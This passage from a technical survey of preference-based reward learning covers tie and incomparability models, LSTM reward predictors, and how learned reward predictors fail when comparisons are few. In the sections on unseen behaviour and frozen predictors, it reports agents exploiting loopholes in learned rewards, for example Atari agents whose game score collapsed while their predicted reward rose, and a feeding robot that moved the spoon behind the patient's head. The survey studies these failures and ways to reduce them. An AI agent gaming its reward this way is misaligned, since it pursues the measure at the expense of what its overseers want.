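The recent tests of these formulas use language models, mostly trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward predictor. Chen and colleagues replaced Bradley–Terry in DPO with each tie model. They assumed that equally good texts tie half the time, which gives θ = 3 and ν = 2.

The researchers used computed scores, not human labels, to choose the tied pairs. For Chinese–English translation, a model produced 32 translations of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries, the researchers first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest predicted gap for each prompt as tied.

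The tied pairs lowered quality under ordinary DPO but not under either tie model. Training with a tie model also kept the language model closer to its starting point. But ordinary DPO was given each tied pair as a win for the text with the slightly higher score. The experiment did not test the half-labels that robot reward predictors use, so it can't show how much a tie model improves on them.

The trained models' predictions for new translation pairs are more relevant to reward predictors. The table gives results for the weakest of three penalties for drifting from the starting model. The accuracy columns show how often the Rao–Kupper formula, applied to the predicted gap, correctly classified pairs as clear or tied.

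| Training | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs | Gap on clear pairs (mean ± s.d.) | Gap on tied pairs (mean ± s.d.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |

The model trained only on clear pairs predicted huge gaps for tied ones, some positive and some negative. A flexible network needs some examples of small differences to learn that they are small, even though Davidson's formula implies that dropping ties causes no bias. Without those examples, it can make confident errors in both directions that average out to nearly zero.

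In the version published in 2025, Chen and colleagues added experiments in which the tie models did better than ordinary DPO on translation and mathematical reasoning. In mathematics, a tied pair consisted of two correct solutions to a problem that the model had solved in all eight attempts. In translation, according to their slides, the tied pairs were those that different quality metrics ranked differently. Such a disagreement is arguably a conflict rather than a tie, but treating it as a tie still helped.

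Liu and colleagues also used language models to label ties, asking Llama 3 and Qwen2 whether the paired answers in a dataset of over 160,000 comparisons were equally good. Llama labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen labelled 3,553. A tie parameter therefore depends on the labeller as much as on the task, and a value that fits one group of annotators may not fit another. The researchers name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

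They also corrected for the shrinkage in data without ties by subtracting the estimated bias from the gap during training. A very small language model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. With a larger model, two judges preferred answers from the corrected version in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner, a modest gain. The correction assumes that people choose at random when options are nearly tied. If they instead follow a slight preference, forced choices are not biased and the correction would introduce an error.

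In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) built another version of Bradley–Terry that accounts for ties, and it consistently outperformed DPO. The method could also train a separate reward model, but *TODO* leaves that to future work.

### Why declining to choose can be rational

A tie model doesn't help with the two toast clips described earlier, A (unhygienic gripper fingers) and B (dropped toast). If A and B were equally good, a clip A+ that is the same as A except that the robot finishes a second sooner would have to be better than B. But someone who could not choose between A and B may well be unable to choose between A+ and B either, although they clearly prefer A+ to A.

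No single reward function can reproduce these three answers if the designer records the first two as ties. The ties require A, B and A+ to have equal rewards, but the preference requires A+ to have a higher reward than A. With one label per comparison, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss puts B's reward halfway between the other two, about 0.76 from each. The agent then learns that B is better than A and A+ is better than B, though the person said neither.

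Standard utility theory rules out incomparability. Under its completeness axiom, a person comparing any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long line of objections to this axiom. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory, had doubts about it. The economist Robert Aumann developed utility theory without it in 1962 and argued that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose violates their rationality. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok set out how to distinguish indecision from indifference.

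A person whose preferences are incomplete can have several utilities, for example one for hygiene and one for keeping the toast off the floor. They prefer an option only if it is at least as good on every utility and better on at least one, which economists call Pareto dominance. If each of two options is better on some utility, the person ranks neither above the other. Their answers are still consistent, because A+ dominates A while neither of them dominates B.

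Psychological experiments provide some support. Drago and colleagues cite a 1992 study in which people put off a decision more often when the options conflicted more, and a 2022 study in which people who were allowed to defer made more consistent choices than people who had to decide.

Accepting "incomparable" as an answer lets the designer learn two aims first, such as clean toast and reliable handling, and decide on the trade-off afterwards with the options in view. Somebody still has to decide how much each aim matters, because the robot can't decline to act when it must choose between them. A forced choice might reveal a leaning, but it leaves the trade-off to whatever an annotator happened to notice in a two-second clip.

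### A model with four answers

Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model to four answers: first better, second better, tie and incomparable. For two aims, the predictor gives each step two rewards. Let D₁ be the total reward for the first aim in the first segment minus the same total in the second segment, and let D₂ be the corresponding difference for the second aim. Let C = |D₁ − D₂|/√2 measure how far apart the two differences are. Each answer has a score:

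| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First better | (D₁ + D₂)/2 |
| Second better | −(D₁ + D₂)/2 |
| Tie | α |
| Incomparable | γC + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of all four exponentials. The parameter α sets how readily the person declares a tie, β sets how readily they call a pair incomparable, and γ is their sensitivity to conflict. With more than two aims, the first two scores use the sum of all the differences, and C becomes the standard deviation of the differences times the square root of the number of aims. With one aim and no incomparable answers, the formula reduces to Davidson's, with ν = exp(α).

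Here are the results for α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 0.5:

| Differences (D₁, D₂) | First better | Second better | Tie | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 21.5% | 21.5% | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| (3, 3) | 88.2% | 0.2% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| (3, −3) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 13.7% | 69.6% |
| (3, 0) | 48.5% | 2.4% | 17.8% | 31.3% |
| (4, −1) | 36.7% | 1.8% | 13.5% | 48.0% |

When the first segment is better by 3 on both aims, 88% of people prefer it. When it is better by 3 on one aim and worse by 3 on the other, 70% call the pair incomparable.

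The row for (3, 0) shows a weakness. The first segment is better on one aim and equal on the other, so the aims don't conflict, yet 31% of answers are "incomparable", because C measures how much the differences vary, whether or not they have opposite signs. Drago and colleagues show that, with two aims, a preference is always more likely than "incomparable" in such cases if γ is below 0.71. With three aims, γ has to be between 0.31 and 0.61. With four or more, no value of γ always makes a preference more likely than "incomparable" in these cases and also makes "incomparable" the most likely answer to every extreme conflict.

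### What remains after dropping incomparable pairs

The probability of "first better" divided by that of "second better" is exp(D₁ + D₂), so the decisive answers follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a gap of D₁ + D₂. An ordinary predictor with one output, trained only on decisive answers, learns the sum of the two aims without bias.

The last two rows of the table illustrate this. In both, the differences add up to 3 and 95.3% of the decisive answers favour the first segment. If the designer instead recorded ties and incomparable pairs as (0.5, 0.5), the fitted gaps would be 1.00 for (3, 0) and 0.73 for (4, −1), so the reward would penalise segments merely for involving a conflict.

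The sum doesn't have to give one unit of each aim the same value. If annotators who do choose treat one more car through the junction as worth ten grams of carbon, the fitted utilities will reflect that rate. This relies on the model's assumption that some annotators choose even when the aims conflict, and that they choose by the sum. An annotator who chooses only when one segment is better on both aims, as in the earlier traffic example, would not reveal the rate.

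But the sum does not show where the aims conflict. Differences of (0, 0) and (3, −3) both add up to zero, so a one-output predictor can't distinguish two identical clips from two clips with opposite faults. An agent trained on it learns one compromise. If the designer later decides that hygiene matters more, they can't adjust the balance in the predictor, and the comparisons that could have separated the two aims are no longer available. Conflicting pairs also yield few usable labels, with only one decisive answer in six at (3, −3).

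### What four answers can and cannot determine

Drago and colleagues prove several limits on learning from such answers. The first applies to any model whose most likely answer is a preference when one segment is far better on every aim, a tie when the segments are equal, and "incomparable" when the aims conflict severely. With two or more aims, no such model has a loss that is convex (bowl-shaped) for every answer.

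Suppose an annotator calls a pair incomparable. In the worked example, the loss is 0.36 if the predictor gives the pair differences of (3, −3) or (−3, 3), and 1.54 if it gives (0, 0). The two opposite predictions have the same loss because the label indicates that the aims conflict but doesn't identify which segment is better on which aim. For some pairs, training may settle on the wrong prediction and stay there because the loss is higher between the two.

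The theory of learning from data covers the case where each aim is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory. If training finds the best possible fit, the bound on its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If training stops at a local minimum that isn't the best fit, the bound has an extra term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and doesn't shrink with more data. With two aims, a procedure can find the best fit by solving a finite number of convex problems. Whether such a procedure exists for three aims is an open question.

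Even a perfect fit leaves some things undetermined. With varied enough comparisons, the answers fix α, β and the sum of the aims, apart from the usual additive constant. The separate aims are harder to recover:

| Number of aims | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| One | Nothing further |
| Two | Which aim is which, and the scale of the conflict |
| Three or more | The scale of the conflict, and an infinite family of ways to mix the aims |

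The scale of the conflict is unknown because a large conflict with low sensitivity produces the same answers as a small conflict with high sensitivity. For example, differences of (3, −3) with γ = 0.5 produce the same answers as (6, −6) with γ = 0.25. Changing the scale can change the meaning of a pair. Doubling the distance between the aims turns (3, 0) into (4.5, −1.5), so a segment that was at least as good on both aims now seems worse on one.

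The remedy is to fix γ at a value that is probably too high, which makes the learned conflict too small. Suppose the learned conflict is half its true size. If the designer then puts all the weight on the first learned aim, the agent optimises a mixture of 75% of that aim and 25% of the other. By varying the weights, the designer can reach any mixture between 25% and 75%. All the resulting behaviours are efficient, meaning that no other behaviour is better on both aims, but the designer cannot obtain more extreme trade-offs.

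With three aims, the model can give the same four probabilities for different conflicts. For example, it does so for differences of (2, −1, −1) and (1.73, −1.73, 0), because they have the same sum and standard deviation. In the first case, a segment is better on one aim and worse on two. In the second, it is better on one, worse on one and equal on the third. Equal weights still lead to the right behaviour, but for very unequal weights the proofs guarantee only approximate efficiency.

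All of this assumes that the designer knows how many aims the task has and what they are, such as speed and safety, and tells the annotators.

A small simulation by Drago and colleagues illustrates the difference between two aims and three. They let an agent wander around a 5 × 5 grid for 20 steps at a time and generated 5,000 comparisons from a synthetic expert who followed their model exactly. One aim was to reach the bottom-right cell and another was to stay near the top row. Many pairs were incomparable because the agent can't be in both places. The learner knew the expert's γ, so the scale was known.

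With two aims, the reward maps averaged over ten runs closely matched the true ones, up to a constant. When the researchers added a third aim, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two maps, and the map for the top row also rewarded the cell in the bottom-right corner. The proofs predict this kind of mixing. The example tests only the reward maps and uses a synthetic expert who behaved as the model assumes, so it doesn't show how well the formula describes human annotators.

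### An LSTM with two reward outputs

The features in the grid simulation count how often the agent visits each cell, so the predictor is memoryless and could not learn that the treasure counts only after the key. The four scores don't require a memoryless predictor, because they use only the totals for each aim. Drago and colleagues leave other kinds of features to future work, so the following design is an extrapolation from their formulas.

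An LSTM needs one change to its architecture, a head with two outputs per step instead of one. If the head is a single linear layer on 64 hidden units, the second output adds 65 parameters. The round of training described earlier stays the same until the step rewards are added up, which now happens separately for each aim. The remaining steps are:

1. Subtract the second segment's totals from the first's to get D₁ and D₂.
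2. Compute the four scores, with γ fixed in advance and α and β learned alongside the network.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, take −ln of the probability of the annotator's answer as the loss, and pass the gradient back through both outputs to the shared memory.

Each answer affects the two aims differently. The table shows the gradients for predicted differences of (3, −3), with the same parameters as before. Training moves each difference in the direction opposite to its gradient.

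| Answer | Gradient for D₁ | Gradient for D₂ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First better | −0.25 | −0.75 | Both rise, mainly the aim on which the first segment is behind |
| Tie | +0.25 | −0.25 | The conflict shrinks |
| Incomparable | −0.11 | +0.11 | The conflict grows |

The two outputs must start with different random weights. If they started identical, D₁ and D₂ would be equal for every pair, C would be at the bottom of its V-shaped curve, and both outputs would normally keep receiving the same gradient.

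After training, the designer must work out which output represents which aim, for example by scoring clips that differ only in speed. Asking annotators a few extra questions about one aim at a time would settle this more directly. The agent also needs a single number to maximise, so the designer chooses weights for the two outputs or trains several agents with different weights and compares their behaviour. Each agent still needs access to the LSTM's memory.

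The interface needs a separate button for unclear clips, because the model attributes incomparable answers to conflicting aims, apart from a constant background rate set by β. If annotators mark unclear clips as incomparable, and those clips mostly show fast movements, the second output will probably learn a conflict about speed that the annotators don't have.

The guarantees that assume fixed features, including the error bounds and the procedure for finding the best fit with two aims, do not apply to an LSTM, which learns its own features. The proof that comparisons leave nothing else undetermined also relies on linear features, so comparisons may leave more undetermined with an LSTM. Freezing a trained LSTM and fitting only a linear head comes closest to the original assumptions, if the LSTM's memory counts as part of the state and the person's aims are weighted sums of the LSTM's features.

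The limits, however, also apply to an LSTM. Swapping the two outputs, or scaling up the conflict and lowering γ to match, leaves all four probabilities unchanged whatever network produced the rewards. The loss still has a ridge between the two valleys, although an LSTM's loss is not convex in its weights even with ordinary comparisons. The result about dropping pairs also holds, since it follows from the ratio of two scores. An LSTM with one output, trained only on decisive answers, would be fitting the sum of the two aims.

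A useful test is therefore to train the same LSTM with one output and with two, and compare their losses on held-out answers of all four kinds. With one output, C is always zero, so the score for "incomparable" is the constant β and the model can account for such answers only through a small total gap. If the second output doesn't lower the held-out loss, the annotators were probably not responding to a conflict between aims, or the LSTM failed to detect it.

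## How predictors fail when comparisons are few

Testing a predictor on held-out pairs is useful only if there are enough of them. If it picks the preferred segment in 75 of 100 held-out pairs, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100), or 8.5 percentage points, in each direction, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 66.5% to 83.5%. Narrowing the interval to two points on each side would take about 1,800 pairs, more than many robot experiments collect in total.

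With only 100 pairs, it is also hard to tell which of two predictors is better. Suppose they disagree on 20 pairs, and the first is right on 13 of those and the second on the other 7. The first is then six percentage points more accurate, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would split 13 to 7 or more unevenly about a quarter of the time.

### What 500 answers can settle

A choice between two segments provides at most one bit of information, enough to distinguish two equally likely possibilities. 500 choices therefore provide at most 500 bits, while the 64-unit LSTM described earlier has 21,760 parameters. Real answers provide less. An answer that is 90% predictable provides 0.47 bits on average, and if people accidentally flip one label in ten, no choice provides more than 0.53 bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that each person provides a few hundred bits per hour.

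Comparisons that share segments also overlap in the information they provide. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) formed every possible pair from 40, 120 or 324 simulated trajectories, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. An oracle labelled the pairs without errors, so the labels contain no information beyond the ranking of the trajectories. Specifying a ranking of 40 trajectories takes 159 bits, and specifying a ranking of 324 takes about 2,240 bits, which is 4% of the number of comparisons among those 324.

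A network with more weights than bits of data can still work well, because many settings of the weights produce the same rewards and training tends to find simple patterns that often hold for new data. But if several patterns fit the comparisons, the network's design and random starting weights determine which one it learns, regardless of what people want.

### Features that accompany good behaviour

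Suppose a robot arm has to reach a target, and in the training trajectories it happens to move slightly faster when it does well. A predictor might learn to give a reward of 0.9 for being at the target plus 0.1 per unit of speed. As long as speeds stay between 0 and 1, it ranks almost all pairs correctly. But an arm that spins at a speed of 50 would earn 5 per step, while an arm that reaches the target at an ordinary speed earns at most 1.

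Tien and colleagues observed a very similar failure, which they call causal confusion, where a predictor relies on a feature that accompanies good behaviour but isn't the reason people prefer it. They trained memoryless predictors on oracle labels for three simulated tasks: an arm touching a target (Reacher), a robot feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot scratching a patient's itch. The success rates are averages over three runs.

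| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 83% |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 6% | 99% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Itch scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

With the largest dataset, the Reacher arm folded up and spun. In all six rows, the failed agents scored higher on the learned reward than agents trained on the true reward did. The failures therefore came from the learned reward, not from the algorithm that trained the agents.

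In the feeding task, nearly all training trajectories approached the patient's mouth from the front. The predictor learned to reward reducing the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two are equivalent until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling beyond that point, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Agents can make this kind of mistake even when the reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) mentions the game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of getting the coin.

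More comparisons helped a lot with feeding but hardly at all with the other two tasks. They also corrected the reward in a fourth task, HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run. With 780 comparisons, the predictor scored a poor runner above a good one, and with 52,326 it ranked them correctly. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the predictor's inputs. When a predictor has learned a coincidental pattern, extra comparisons help only if some of the new trajectories contradict it.

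Held-out accuracy did not reliably reveal these failures, because the test trajectories contained the same coincidences as the training data. In experiments with imperfect simulated annotators, one predictor reached 99.5% validation accuracy but led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on fewer comparisons and reached 98.5%. Larger networks tended to do worse on the small datasets.

Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on Reacher. It did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the predictor needs. When Tien and colleagues removed a relevant input, information about the food, from the feeding predictor, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but did not keep the food on it. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without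 information about the food.

A wrong reward can also be harmless. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a predictor fitted directly to true rewards in a small grid gave very different outputs after the researchers added a second goal. Agents trained on it still did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, because many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. In another version of the grid, though, the behaviour the predictor encouraged would have earned nothing.

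### Behaviour that nobody has compared

Training an agent means searching for behaviours with high predicted reward, and this search also finds the predictor's largest errors. Suppose 1,000 behaviours have never been compared, all have a true reward of 0, and the predictor's errors on them are random with a standard deviation of 1. The largest error will be about 3.2 on average. An agent that finds the behaviour with this error will choose it over a familiar one with a true reward of 2, even though the predictor's typical error is much smaller.

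In an early example from 2017, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start of training and saw endless volleys in Pong. Their Atari tests generally used 5,500 oracle labels, so the problem was what the comparisons covered as well as how many there were.

A year later, Ibarz and colleagues deliberately looked for such errors. They first trained predictors and agents together on nine Atari games, with up to 6,800 labels per game. They then froze the predictor from the best run for each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have been easier for the agent, because the predictor was fully trained from the beginning.

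The new agent did not do significantly better than the original one in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward kept rising as the agent learned to exploit a loophole, while the game score collapsed. Joint training had prevented this because new labels marked an exploit as bad soon after the agent began to use it regularly. The agent's score still dropped temporarily in some jointly trained runs, especially when the labels contained errors.

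### New agents on an old predictor

A predictor that trained one agent successfully may fail when reused, for example with a better learning algorithm or a larger policy network. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, using memoryless predictors and simulated labels with Bradley–Terry errors.

On HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons in 50 rounds, or about 40 per round, and varied how much the agent practised between rounds, from about 20,000 steps to 160,000. More practice made the original agents better but made new agents trained on the finished predictor worse. This result is unlikely to be due to chance, because they trained ten predictors for each amount of practice and five new agents on each predictor.

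They suggest that an agent with plenty of practice soon runs well, so most comparisons are between good runs. A new agent starts by flailing, but the predictor has seen few comparisons that show which kinds of flailing are closer to running. This is a hypothesis, and more practice did not have the same effect in a simple 10 × 10 grid.

A larger grid has an inside room with positive rewards and an outside room, connected by a narrow gap. The original agents mostly stayed inside, so the 2,500 comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and single networks predicted very high rewards for some outside cells by accident. Some new agents went there and earned almost nothing, although others did better than the original agents.

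When the predictor averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The example with 1,000 worthless behaviours suggests why. If the five networks' errors are independent, averaging reduces their standard deviation from 1 to 0.45 and the largest error from 3.2 to about 1.4, which is no longer enough to rank a worthless behaviour above one worth 2. Real networks trained on overlapping data share some errors, so the benefit is usually smaller. The ensemble hardly affected the original agents, so watching them would not have shown that it was needed.

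*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects a flawed reward instead of learning one from scratch, which leaves less to learn. New agents trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the repair, so the paper recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as those agents.

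Early and colleagues also trained new agents on frozen LSTM predictors, mostly with good results, but those predictors had learned from thousands of varied trajectories. A few hundred comparisons of an already competent agent would provide much less coverage.

Anyone who plans to reuse a predictor can run the same test without a true reward by freezing the predictor, training several new agents from different random starts, and asking people to compare the new agents' behaviour with the original agent's. The test takes computing time but only a few minutes of human attention.

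### Choosing which pairs to show

When comparisons are scarce, it seems sensible to collect them for the most informative pairs. Lee and colleagues describe several ways of choosing these pairs. Entropy sampling picks pairs for which a single predictor gives a preference probability close to one half. Disagreement sampling picks pairs on which the members of an ensemble differ most. Coverage sampling spreads out its choices so that no candidate pair is far from a chosen one.

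Suppose three predictors all give the first segment of a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred. Because their predictions are identical, the answer can't show which predictor is right. For another pair, they give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is again 0.5, but the answer provides 0.35 bits of information about which predictor is right. Disagreement sampling would choose the second pair, while entropy sampling based on only the middle predictor would rank the two pairs equally.

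Disagreement sampling has a mixed record. It made results worse on some tasks for Christiano and colleagues and did no better than random choice for Ibarz and colleagues. One possible reason is that the networks' predictions differ most on strange behaviour, which may be hard to judge on video and may not matter once the agent has improved.

Disagreement sampling did better in other experiments. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), it beat random choice on HalfCheetah after 25, 50 or 100 initial comparisons. The advantage was largest after 50, with a score of 41.6 against 34.2. The paper suggests that 25 comparisons are too few to train an ensemble whose disagreement is informative, and that 100 are enough to learn this reward without selecting comparisons carefully. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware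 Rewards* (2024) used disagreement sampling throughout because it reliably produced the best policies.

*UBP2* (2026) argues that when comparisons are limited, exploration should make each one informative. *LEMUR* (2026), which learns from several teachers with conflicting preferences, tested choosing comparisons at random against entropy sampling from ten times as many candidates. Entropy sampling brought only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour each comparison covered mattered more.

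That last result is relevant to an LSTM, which needs the key and the treasure in the same segment. Longer clips may therefore help more than carefully chosen short ones. Whatever rule selects the training pairs, the held-out pairs should be random. A set chosen for disagreement contains unusually difficult pairs, so it doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary behaviour.

### Time as a shortcut for an LSTM

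Researchers measured all of these failures on predictors without learned memory, and mostly with simulated labels. An LSTM is probably at least as vulnerable to coincidental patterns, because its inputs can contain more of them. The Reacher predictor received 13 numbers at each step, whereas an LSTM at step 50 of the same task could use 650 from the steps so far. The claim about LSTMs is an inference, as is much of what follows.

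An LSTM can count steps, so it can add an amount b_t to the reward at step t, whatever the agent does. Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot correct these amounts. With 50-step segments, both gain b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅₀, so the score gap, the loss and the gradient stay the same. A memoryless predictor can only add the same constant at every step, while an LSTM can add up to 50 different amounts. A penalty on large weights will tend to keep them small.

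Like that constant, these extra rewards do little harm if every episode has the same length and the LSTM starts each one with an empty memory. But if the agent can end an episode early, it may stop just before a run of negative rewards or keep going to collect positive ones.

A predictor can also learn a shortcut that combines time with a real event. Fetching the key takes a while, so an agent that has the key usually reaches the treasure late in the segment. The rule "at the treasure after step 25" may then fit the labels as well as "at the treasure after visiting the key". An agent could satisfy the first rule by going straight to the treasure and waiting. Only segments that show the agent at the treasure late and without the key can distinguish the two rules. If one segment in 200 is like this, the 200 segments in 100 comparisons will include one on average, but have a 37% chance of including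 none.

In experiments by Early and colleagues, LSTMs learned to keep time on the Timer task and to reward mere waiting on the Key task. These results make it plausible that an LSTM fitted to a few hundred comparisons would use time as a shortcut, but Early and colleagues did not test this.

Reward-predicting LSTMs may drift on episodes longer than their training segments, but this is also an inference. If an LSTM is trained on 50-step segments, the data doesn't determine what it will add at step 51 or step 500. The leaking memory cell described earlier shows how drift could happen, and similar failures have appeared in other recurrent networks. Rewards that depend on time increase the risk.

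A designer can check for both problems without new labels. The designer can detect a hidden clock by feeding the LSTM a trajectory in which the agent stands still and plotting the predicted reward, which should stay flat unless time matters to the task. The designer can detect drift by running the LSTM over the same 50 steps twice, once with an empty memory and once after several hundred uneventful steps. The two sets of rewards should be nearly identical.

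### Collecting labels throughout training

The best-supported remedy is to keep asking for comparisons while the agent learns. In the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues, lasting exploitation occurred only when the labels had stopped. Christiano and colleagues made the labelling rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so the second million steps receive about as many labels as the third and fourth million together. This gives the predictor many labels early and leaves some for behaviour that appears later.

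Adding comparisons of the latest agent's trajectories doesn't always correct a predictor that has learned the wrong features. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with the original trajectories, and trained the predictor and the agent further. The predictor's test error stayed very low, and the agent's behaviour stayed poor. The new pairs may have made up too small a share of the data. With 324 original trajectories, the first round would add 3,285 pairs to the existing 52,326.

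McKinney and colleagues also collected labels throughout training, but this protected only the original agents, not the new ones. A predictor meant for reuse needs comparisons of clumsy behaviour as well, so it may be unwise to discard old labels as the agent improves. Even keeping them may not be enough. In the grid experiments, some agents trained on single networks failed even though a tenth of the comparisons came from random behaviour at the start.

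Demonstrations can make up for some of the missing comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the agent to imitate an expert player, then used comparisons to improve it. This typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye because they never reached anything worth comparing.

The researchers also paired clips of the agent's early play with clips of the expert and automatically labelled the expert's clip as better. This added two labels for every initial comparison without more work for the annotator. It helped in the three games where exploration is hardest but did harm in Breakout, where the expert had played badly.

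### Giving the predictor less to learn

Another approach is to reuse features a network has already learned from other data, so that the labels only have to train a small part of it. A team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried this in 2020 with features from a trained agent. They reasoned that an agent dealing with a person may already have learned something about what the person wants. They added new layers to part of the agent's network and trained the result on 50 labels. Each label recorded whether a simulated person's preference was satisfied, so these were not comparisons.

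In a small gridworld, the agent collected apples, and a simulated person switched on an electric fence if it took too many. The predictor built on the agent's network did better than one trained from scratch on the same 50 labels. In an environment based on the game Doom, where the label depended on whom the simulated person was attacking, the agent's features gave no advantage. The team averaged its results over ten runs and then stopped working on predictors built on the agent's network.

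Ibarz and colleagues also saw no significant improvement on Atari when they pretrained the image-processing layers, shared weights between the predictor and the policy, or trained the predictor partly on unlabelled data. Rajaram and colleagues had more success reusing labels. Their method, SARA, could use preferences about a one-legged robot to estimate rewards for a two-legged one.

An LSTM can first be trained on unlabelled trajectories to predict the next observation from the current action and everything before it, but this may not teach it to remember what affects the reward. In the key example, having the key changes the reward but not how the agent moves, so the LSTM could predict every next position perfectly without remembering the key. Predicting the agent's next action might work better, because an agent that has learned the task heads for the treasure only after it has the key.

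A designer can also replace the network with a much simpler predictor, such as the decision tree in *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022). The tree sorts steps by simple rules, such as whether a distance is above some threshold, and gives all steps in the same group, or leaf, the same reward. Trees with about 20 leaves were broadly competitive with neural networks on simulated aircraft manoeuvres and coped well with limited or corrupted data. A few hundred bits constrain 20 rewards much more tightly than 20,000 weights, and a person can read the tree to look for rules that make no sense. These trees have no memory, so somebody would have to supply an input such as "has the key".

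### Ensembles that model uncertainty

In the usual ensemble, each network learns separately and the designer averages the results. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used the networks' disagreement in the loss as well. Their task was to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. The reward for each step has a mean μ_t and a standard deviation σ_t, both calculated from the outputs of five small memoryless networks. The predicted probability of preferring the first segment is

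P = Φ((M₁ − M₂) / √(V₁ + V₂)),

where M is the sum of the means over a segment, V is the sum of the squared standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function.

Suppose the means favour the first of two 60-step segments by 0.5. If the networks differ by a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step, P is 0.82. If they differ by 0.2, P is only 0.59, because the same gap is weaker evidence when the networks disagree more. The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but a network whose prediction is too high at one moment of a loop will probably also predict too high at the next. If the errors within a segment were all the same, a standard deviation of 0.05 per step would give the 60-step total a standard deviation of 3, rather than the 0.39 that independence implies, so P can be much too close to 0 or 1.

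The method also gives the agent a random bonus that tends to be larger where the networks disagree, which encourages the agent to try behaviour that needs labels. Before each round of training, the method resets the network that did worst on the newest comparisons.

The next table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, with 1,000 oracle labels and three runs for each row. The second task is a simulated walking robot. Each score is the best the agents reached during training, followed by the standard deviation.

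| Training | Drone loops | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Standard preference learning | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With uncertainty in the loss | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
| With the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With resets as well (full method) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone task, the full method reached 88.4% of the score obtained with the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for standard preference learning. The difference is large, but chance could explain it, because there were only three runs and the scores varied so widely that the difference is about 1.4 times its standard error. It is also unclear which part of the method accounts for the improvement. Without the resets, the bonus lowered the drone score below the standard method's, although it raised the walking score. The walking results varied less, and the full method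 reached 88% of the score obtained with that task's own reward, compared with 77% for the standard method.

The bonus for disagreement makes sense only while new labels are arriving. It draws the agent towards behaviour that the predictor has had little training on, and the next round of comparisons can then correct any mistakes. With a frozen predictor, the same bonus would lead the agent to the places where McKinney and colleagues found false rewards, so penalising disagreement would be safer.

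Merk and colleagues also trained the drone on human comparisons. One person judged 1,064 pairs and answered "I can't tell" for 64 of them, which left 1,000 usable labels. Training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The resulting policy flew loops on a real drone, and a second policy trained from human comparisons flew a vertical figure of eight. Policies trained with the hand-written reward or with standard preference learning also flew the loops on the real drone, so the flights do not show that the new method was necessary.

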